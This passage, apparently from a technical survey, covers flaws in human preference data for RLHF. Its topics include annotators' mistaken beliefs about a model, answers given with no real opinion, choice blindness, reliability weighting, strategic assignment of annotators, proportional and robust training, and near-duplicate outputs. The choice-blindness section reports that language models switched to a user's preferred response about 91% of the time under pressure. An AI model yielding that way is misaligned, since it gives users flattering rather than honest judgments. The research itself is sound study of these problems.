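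Suppose a coding agent has to update a customer database. It can change the live database directly, which is worth 10 if the update works and −40 if it fails. Testing the update on a copy first is slower and always worth 6. An annotator who thinks the agent succeeds 95% of the time values the direct plan at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5. With α = 1, this annotator honestly chooses the direct plan 82% of the time. But if the trained agent really succeeds 80% of the time, the direct plan is worth 0, and someone who knew this would almost never choose it. The direct plan is better only if the agent succeeds more than 92% of the time.

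A strategyproof rule would not correct this answer, because the annotator already wants what the developer wants. Taking a median would not help either if most annotators had seen the same impressive demonstration. Information helps, as the pharmacist's knowledge of the dangerous dose does when values are interdependent.

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If the annotator is wrong by δ about the value of one action in one state, the trained agent's expected reward falls short by at most

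δ/(1 − γ).

The shortfall is relative to the best agent that any labelling of the same clips could have produced. In the database example, δ is 7.5. If the agent does the job once (γ = 0), the limit is 7.5 and the actual loss is 6. With γ = 0.9, the limit is ten times as high because the agent may repeat the mistake.

The proof assumes that each clip lasts one step, that annotators answer without noise, and that the agent learns a separate choice for every state and follows every label. In a language model, a wrong label about one situation can change behaviour in others. When there are several errors, Dandekar and colleagues replace δ with the largest, which seems too optimistic. Suppose two plans are worth 10 and 8.2, but an annotator values them at 9 and 9.2, an error of 1 each. The agent picks the worse plan and loses 1.8, so the limit should be 2δ/(1 − γ).

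They also tested mistaken beliefs in a simulated grid with cliffs. When the agent acted at random half the time, labels from an annotator who expected no random actions led to an average return of −8.45, against −7.36 with correct expectations. Underrating the agent reduced the return more. For an agent that never acted at random, the return was 7.92 with correct expectations and 3.47 if the annotator expected random actions half the time. But correct beliefs did not always give the best result. When the agent acted at random 10% of the time, labels from an annotator who expected no random actions led to a higher return (3.11) than labels from one who knew the true rate (1.47).

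The study with people used a driving simulator and three groups of 46. Before comparing clips, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All showed legal driving, but one clip in each pair was faster and left less room for error. People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we draw one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crashes will be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the reverse.

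Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video, and the analysis kept only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. So two very different videos can lead annotators to give different labels, but we can't tell from this how wrong ordinary annotators are about the models they judge. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators a representative sample of the current model's behaviour before they start. A developer who showed only the model's successes would be manipulating the labels.

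### Answers with no opinion behind them

Some annotators have no opinion on the question they are asked. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer such questions anyway, and may answer differently a few months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check for such answers before they consider how to combine preferences. They place answers on a scale from no opinion, which carries no information about the annotator's values, through opinions formed on the spot, to firm preferences. Answers from people who misread the task form a separate category.

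To illustrate the scale, they looked at 44 cases in which one person rated the same chatbot reply more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The cases came from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies.

| Kind of answer | Example | Ratings by one person | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 57% |
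| Opinion formed on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 32% |
| Task misread | A reply that only repeats the question | 47, 1 | 9% |
| Real but unsettled opinion | A reply that agrees with a political statement | 63, 85 | 2% |

These shares depend on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly have opinions about. They also cover only people who contradicted themselves, so they do not show how common each kind of answer is overall. In PRISM, ratings differed by 15 points or more in 20% of pairs of repeated or nearly repeated items under Ghafouri and colleagues' main count, and in 55% under a much broader count.

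Mistaken, careless or undecided annotators do more harm when their answers lean in one direction. Suppose 70% of people with an opinion prefer output a to output b, but 40% of annotators have no opinion. If those annotators toss a coin, a still wins 62% of comparisons. The reward model will understate the difference between the outputs but rank them correctly. If those annotators all pick the longer output instead, and b is longer, a wins only 42% and the ranking is reversed.

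Wording can cause this sort of lean. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

### Choice blindness

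A developer might try to catch unreliable labels by asking annotators to confirm or explain their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows how weak this check can be. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, a new page showed the response they had picked and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

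People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had earlier found it when people chose between photographs of faces. In Wu's study, one participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star and then, after the swap, praised the accuracy of the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet.

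But people who don't object can still have a preference. In 34.5% of the swaps, the justification matched the response that the person had originally chosen, and in only 21% did it clearly match the substitute. Most of the rest were too vague to tell. Nine people who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. The swaps came after the website had recorded the choice, so they did not change any labels, and the page showed only one response, which made the swap harder to notice. The result is a problem for safeguards that rely on people objecting. Under the compromise rule, for example, annotators could lose their veto if they failed to notice that a proposed output was not one they had accepted.

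Wu also told fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025 that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error, and the others accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models gave in to pressure much more often. When the user correctly stated the model's choice but called the other response much better, the typical model switched to that response 91% of the time.

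In a third experiment, Wu reversed some labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, and trained reward models on the result. Reversing a random share s of labels multiplies every win rate's distance from 50% by 1 − 2s, so we would expect the gap between good and bad responses to halve when about 25% of labels are reversed. It halved at 16% for a reward model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion.

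A developer could easily miss the problem, because reversing 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred response by only 0.9 percentage points. The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left most of the signal intact, while reversing the 30% with the closest scores nearly destroyed it. Undecided annotators are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, although nobody has shown that they get close to 30% of all labels wrong.

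### Giving reliable annotators more weight

Payments that reward care are one response to unreliable labels. Another is to estimate how reliable each annotator is and adjust their influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this in four steps:

1. Assume that each comparison has a true answer: one response is better, or they tie.
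2. Estimate the true answers and each annotator's error rates together, going back and forth between the two until they settle.
3. Drop the comparisons whose estimated answer is a tie.
4. Train on the rest, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree.

The weight is ½(tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1), where H is the entropy of the annotators' reliability-weighted votes and λ is chosen by the developer. H is 0 if the annotators all agree and 1 if their weighted votes split evenly.

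This method improved most benchmark scores. On a set of difficult prompts, it raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model trained with DPO from 43.7% to 46.6%, but the rate for a similar Qwen model fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. These benchmarks measure how often a model's answers beat another model's, not whose preferences the trained model serves.

The first step causes problems when people want different things. Suppose five annotators judge pairs of answers in which one mentions the Pell Grant and the other does not. Four always prefer the answer without it, and the fifth, from a low-income family, always prefers the answer with it. Leaving ties aside, the method counts the fifth annotator as wrong every time and assigns them a reliability of zero. It then treats each 4-to-1 vote as unanimous. With λ = 1, each pair gets a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.64 if all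 five had counted equally, so the chatbot is trained more strongly to leave the grant out. An annotator who agreed with the others on other topics would keep some influence.

Huang and colleagues say that the "true answer" in their method is a statistical summary and is not meant to force one correct answer on everybody. But in one of their datasets, the method raised the share of comparisons dropped as ties from 12% to 29%. They take this as a sign that it removes ambiguous cases, but some of those cases could equally be real disagreements. They also found that the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had mostly labelled very few comparisons, so the method can wrongly rate a newcomer as careless.

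### Removing noise or removing dissent

All such filtering may remove minority views along with the noise. The harm ratings in PluriHarms allow a partial test of this. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests and moves the average rating by over 13 points out of 100.

The second figure overstates the effect of the filter. The detailed results show that 13.19 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half and the less consistent half. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, dropping one would move the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

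The changed verdicts are hard to interpret too. In simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when the panel came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 when it came only from the less consistent half. Small panels vary by chance, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many verdicts would change if they dropped half the annotators at random.

Annotators with higher inconsistency scores, whom the filter removes, tended to rate requests as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65). Race, sex, age, income and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent. So the filter seems to spare demographic minorities, at least among these 100 people, but it does remove a more permissive point of view.

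Part of the reason may be how the researchers measured inconsistency. They took each person's ratings of different requests on one theme, such as privacy, and compared their variance with that of random sets of the same person's ratings. They did not ask the same question twice. Suppose one annotator rates five privacy requests at 90 each, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Both might give the same ratings again next week. But the first has a variance of 0 and the second a variance of 800, so unless their other ratings differ a great deal, the filter keeps the first and drops the second. The filter can therefore count careful distinctions as inconsistency, and people who consider everything harmful will look especially reliable.

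Individual answers can also be noisy when people really do differ. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found stable differences in what PRISM's participants rewarded, even though estimates of any one person's preferences from a short history were hard to reproduce. Dropping everyone with noisy answers would discard some of those differences.

Asking the same question again is a better test, because a consistent dissenter passes it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but the earlier example needed about 110 repeats to pick out annotators who are careful only 80% of the time. Repeats also measure only consistency, so they cannot reveal that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

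## Errors about who is asked and what they are asked

Honest and careful annotators can still produce a misleading dataset if the developer asks the wrong people about a particular output, recruits groups in the wrong proportions, or shows everyone too many versions of the same answer.

### Choosing who judges what

A model can learn a population's preferences incorrectly even when the pool of annotators matches that population exactly. Each annotator has time to judge only some of the outputs, so somebody has to decide who judges which. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies a collector who makes this decision strategically. The collector can't change anyone's answers or how many outputs each person judges. Each output must also keep the same number of judges and, where the developer sets demographic quotas, the same number from each group.

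In their example, Alice is more likely than Bob to label health answers unsafe and less likely to label political answers unsafe. Suppose Alice labels 60% of health answers and 30% of political answers unsafe, and Bob's rates are the reverse. If Alice judges a political answer and Bob judges a health answer, each answer has a 30% chance of being labeled unsafe. If they swap tasks, that chance rises to 60%. Both people are honest either way, and a count of who took part would be the same.

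The collector chooses the assignment before anyone has judged the new items, in three steps:

1. Use past judgments to predict how people in general would rate each new item.
2. Adjust the prediction for each person by how far their past ratings of similar items differed from the general prediction.
3. Among all the permitted assignments, pick the one with the highest total predicted rating, or the lowest.

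This collector needs annotators whose strictness varies with the subject. Workloads are fixed, so if an annotator is equally strict about everything, their strictness adds the same amount to the total whichever items they judge.

Liu and colleagues simulated this with datasets in which people had already judged many items. They trained a model on only the judgments that the collector's assignment would have gathered, and compared it with models trained in the same way for six assignments that ignored people's past judgments. The table shows how much the collector raised the share of chatbot responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe.

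| Data | Change in flags (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 104 people, first split of the items | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| The same people, second split | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| 144 people, 3 judgments each | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| 144 people, 9 judgments each | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first two rows come from the same dataset, so the effect depends heavily on which items people judge. The last row is the least certain. In an earlier comparison with only two neutral assignments, the steered model flagged 5.5 points fewer responses than the neutral ones. Models trained on different neutral assignments also disagreed on 13% of decisions in that design, so chance variation in who judges which items can matter as much as deliberate steering.

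The results were steadier for 48 people's ratings of hazards in road videos. With three people per video, the collector could raise the model's average score by 3.6 points out of 100 or lower it by 3.5. Lowering the score barely affected accuracy (the mean squared error rose from 0.0419 to 0.0424), so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably have missed it.

The collector needs to know a lot about each person. The gap between models steered up and models steered down was 7.0 points with 288 past ratings per person, but only 2.3 points with 16. The gap disappeared when the researchers kept each person's past deviations but shuffled which videos they belonged to.

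Fixing some of the assignments in advance limits the collector. When a rule that ignored past judgments fixed half of the video assignments, the gap fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, and from 9.0 to 3.5 for a second type of model. The developer lost no ratings by doing this. Another remedy was to group videos with similar content and fix how many each person judged from each group. The gap was 5.0 points with these groups, compared with 6.5 with arbitrary groups of the same sizes. This did not clearly help on the chatbot data.

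In theory, the collector can have much more power than in these experiments. Liu and colleagues construct a population of 27 people who rank three outputs. If everyone compares all three pairs, each pair splits 15 to 12. If everyone compares only two pairs, so that each pair gets 18 answers, a collector who knows the rankings can reverse any of the three majorities, to 10 against 8, by choosing who compares which pairs. Large majorities are safer, since no choice of nine missing answers per pair can reverse a split of 18 to 9.

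All of this assumes honest judgments. The developer needs group labels only to enforce demographic quotas. The experiments do not show that any company has steered a model this way, but a company could do so by accident. If it has nurses judge health answers, and they are stricter than other raters, the model will become stricter too. That may be an improvement if the nurses know more, but a developer who records only how many people took part will not know about the change.

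### Giving each group its share

The next error is in the weight each group gets. In the three-group example, b loses if group 2 is 33% of the pool instead of 35%, so with a small KL penalty this slight recruiting error changes the model completely. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the model produce each person's favourite output roughly in proportion to the share of people who favour it.

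Random dictatorship does this exactly, but it needs to know people's favourites, and a dataset of comparisons may not reveal them. Suppose half the population ranks the outputs a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Every pair splits evenly. The same is true if the halves rank them b, a, c and c, a, b. The comparisons are identical, although a is the favourite of half the first population and of nobody in the second.

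Comparisons do limit how large each group can be. In the three-group example, only 35% of people prefer b to a. Everyone whose favourite is b must be among them, so b's group is at most 35% of the population. In general, the limit for output i is

u_i = the smallest share of people who prefer i to any one other output.

The limits for a, b and c are 40%, 35% and 25%. The true shares cannot exceed these limits, and the limits add up to exactly 100%, so they must be the true shares. This gives the developer the sizes of all three groups without any group labels.

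When the limits add up to more than 100%, as they usually do, Kim and colleagues have the model produce each output with probability equal to its limit u_i divided by the sum of all the limits. In the three-group example, the model produces a 40% of the time, b 35% and c 25%. If a recruiting error leaves group 2 with only 33% of the pool, b's probability falls to 33% instead of to almost nothing. The error still affects the model's outputs, but only in proportion to its size.

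Kim and colleagues propose two axioms. One of them, population-proportional alignment, requires the model to produce each group's favourite output with probability at least α times the group's share of the population, where α can depend on the population but must be above zero. Nash learning and RLHF without a KL penalty both violate this axiom, because with two outputs and a 51–49 split they always produce the majority's favourite.

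No method that uses only the comparison totals can guarantee an α above 2/M for M outputs. In the example where all three pairs split evenly, some output must get a probability of at most one third. That output could be the favourite of half the population, so α can be at most two thirds.

The second axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain for its favourite by misreporting. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, a group with a true share w can never raise its favourite's probability above

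(1 + w)/2.

This limit is weak for small groups, since it is 50.5% for a group that is 1% of the population. A tighter limit is u/(u + 1 − w), where u is the limit for the group's favourite when everyone is honest. In the three-group example, the tighter limit equals each group's true share, so no group can get more of its favourite by lying.

Kim and colleagues' rule can often pick an option that few voters rank first, and this can be reasonable if most voters prefer that option to each alternative. For the 1,000 voters with different favourites and the same second choice, the shared second choice has a u of 99.9%, because it loses only one vote in each contest, while each favourite has a u of 0.1%. The rule therefore picks the shared second choice half the time.

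The second axiom covers only a group's favourite, so it does not make the rule strategyproof. Suppose group 3 again moves a to the top of its ranking. The limits become 65% for a, 35% for b and 25% for c, and the model produces a 52% of the time, b 28% and c 20%. Group 3 values c at 1, a at 0.5 and b at 0, so its expected utility rises from 0.45 to 0.46. It still gains by lying, but only by 0.01, compared with 0.5 under Borda.

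Kim and colleagues tested the proportional rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the proportional rule. However, the proportional rule gave every film at least 49% of the probability that its number of fans would justify, while RLHF gave some films none. When a single group manipulated its reports, its favourite gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under a version of the proportional rule that slightly favours popular films.

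The results for language models are weaker. With simulated people who preferred different colours, the model trained by the proportional rule beat the original model 62% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO. It gave the worst-served colour 9% of its share, while DPO gave it almost nothing. In a test on answers written in different styles, the worst-served group got 50% of its share under the proportional rule and 38% under DPO, but a language model supplied the comparisons and sorted the answers into groups.

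### Training for the worst nearby population

A developer may know that its sample is imperfect without knowing in which direction. Distributionally robust training assumes that the real population lies within some distance ρ of the sample and prepares for the worst one. It chooses the model that minimises

the largest average loss over all populations within ρ of the sample.

The loss on a comparison is −log of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's answer. Total variation is a simple measure of the distance between two populations. It is the share of the first population that one would have to replace to get the second.

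In the Pell Grant example, suppose the 80% of annotators who want the grant left out are all high-income and the other 20% are all low-income. Ordinary training predicts that 80% of people want the grant left out. This prediction does badly for low-income users, so the worst population within ρ has as many of them as possible. The robust prediction is therefore 80% minus ρ, but never below 50%.

| ρ | Predicted share who want the grant left out | Loss if users are 80% high-income | Loss if users are 60% high-income |
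|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 or more | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With ρ = 0.2, the developer accepts an extra loss of 0.09 if the sample was right to avoid a loss of 0.10 if users are 60% high-income. With ρ = 0.3 or more, the model learns nothing from the comparisons.

The robust model predicts people's answers better after such a shift, but training the chatbot on it does not necessarily make them better off. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a prediction of 60% still makes the chatbot leave the grant out 98% of the time. No value of ρ makes the chatbot more likely to mention the grant than to leave it out, although mentioning it would raise average utility in both populations.

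*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses this distance for the shares of different groups and adds separate distances for changes in the prompts people write and in the preferences within each group. It needs a group label for every comparison, and its guarantee depends on the smallest group. Halving the bound on the error in the model's parameters takes about 16 times as many comparisons from that group.

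Other methods don't need labels. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) reweights the examples in each small batch of training data, within the permitted distance, so that the hardest ones count more. It does this both when fitting the reward model and when training the language model, and also applies it to DPO. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops two versions of DPO, one of which multiplies each comparison's weight by e^(loss/τ), where a smaller τ gives more protection.

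The reported gains are uneven. Mandal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model and tested it on data unlike its training data. The scores in the table are out of 100.

| ρ | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, MT Bench | DPO, HHH Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3 | 61.1 | 69.2 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 62.5 | 69.0 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 64.4 | 68.5 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 63.5 | 70.6 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 62.5 | 64.5 |

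The best distance for the reward model was 0.2, and even there the gain was only about as large as the standard error. At 0.4, the reward model's score had fallen by 11 points. At 1.0, every possible population is within range, so training can put all its weight on the single hardest comparison in each batch. DPO tolerated larger distances, and its best value differed between the two tests. A developer would need data from the new population to choose the distance ρ well, and could train on that data instead.

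Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary DPO got steadily worse, while the robust versions stayed stable. On general benchmarks, robust training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's instruction-following score from 0.62 to as much as 0.75 but lowered its multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36 or less. Neither test used new groups of people.

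Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, proved that under extra conditions, the error of robust training can fall as fast as that of ordinary DPO as comparisons are added. Halving Xu and colleagues' earlier bound on the error takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. Sahu and Wells also found and closed a gap in Xu and colleagues' proof, which had applied a result for a fixed model to a model chosen using the data.

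A developer without group labels could try to make ρ large enough to protect any group above a certain size. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, calculated how large. They measured distance by the average squared proportional change in how common each kind of example is. To cover a group with share α, a distance of

(1/α − 1)²

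is enough. This is 1 for half the population, 16 for a fifth and 81 for a tenth. Their method raised satisfaction among minority users in a test of text autocompletion with people recruited online.

But a set that large contains many populations that the developer has no reason to expect. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) points out that the worst of them may involve changes within groups that are unrelated to the groups' sizes. The resulting bound then gives little information about how the model would perform under a demographic shift. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the choice of distance measure matters as well as ρ, and that too much caution can lower average utility.

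None of these methods accounts for annotators who lie to influence the model, and Xu and colleagues' weighting could amplify their lies. With τ = 1 in the chatbot example, training settles on a prediction of 67%, and each answer in favour of mentioning the grant counts twice as much as each answer against. This helps if the sample has too few low-income students, but the method gives the same extra weight to any answer that is surprising given the model's predictions, including a careless one or a coordinated lie.

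### Near-duplicate outputs

The selection of outputs can distort the result even if the annotators represent the population perfectly. Models often generate several nearly identical answers to a prompt, which can cause the same kind of problem as many copies of one candidate in an election. Economists call a voting rule independent of clones if such copies don't affect the result.

Borda is not independent of clones, so the usual Bradley–Terry fit is not either. Suppose the three-group dataset also includes b′, a copy of b with one adjective changed. Everyone treats b and b′ alike, so each beats the other half the time.

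| Outputs compared | Total win rate of a | Total win rate of b | Total win rate of c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.85 | b |
| a, b, b′, c | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.10 | a |

Output a beats b 65% of the time, so adding a copy of b gives output a one more contest that it usually wins. Output b then loses because it was duplicated, even though nobody changed their mind or lied.

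*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) corrects this by giving less weight to outputs that resemble others. It represents each output as a point in a space of features. An output's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other output in the dataset. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two outputs' weights.

If b and b′ split the weight that b had alone, a's weighted average win rate is 0.517 and b's is 0.533, counting an output against itself as half a win. Output b therefore wins, as it did without the copy.

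The original and its copy need not split the weight evenly. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, three outputs lie at three corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth output near the last one cuts the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone. This change shrinks as the copy gets closer to the original, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that a close enough copy has an arbitrarily small effect on the fitted rewards, provided that the dataset reflects the population's true preferences for every pair and that people's rewards change only gradually with the features.

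That last assumption can fail for text. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose may have almost the same features, even when only one is safe. The method would treat them as near-copies and reduce the weight of both.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method by having a language model write descriptions of Paris and play annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary fitting, adding near-copies of descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weights, the rewards hardly changed. The test used one prompt and no human annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

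The weighting needs no group labels, but it assumes honest comparisons. It can stop someone who supplies outputs from changing the result by submitting copies, but it does not stop annotators from lying. When the outputs are evenly spread, all the weights are equal and the method is the same as the ordinary fit, so Group 3 would gain from the same lie as before.

Copies also distort the results of the proportional rule, but in the opposite direction. In the three-group example, b and b′ each have a limit of 35%, so the four limits add up to 135%. The model then produces one of the two copies 52% of the time, although b is the favourite of only 35% of people. A developer using that rule would first have to merge the copies. Nash learning avoids the problem because it still gives a 50% and c 30%, and can divide b's 20% between the two copies.
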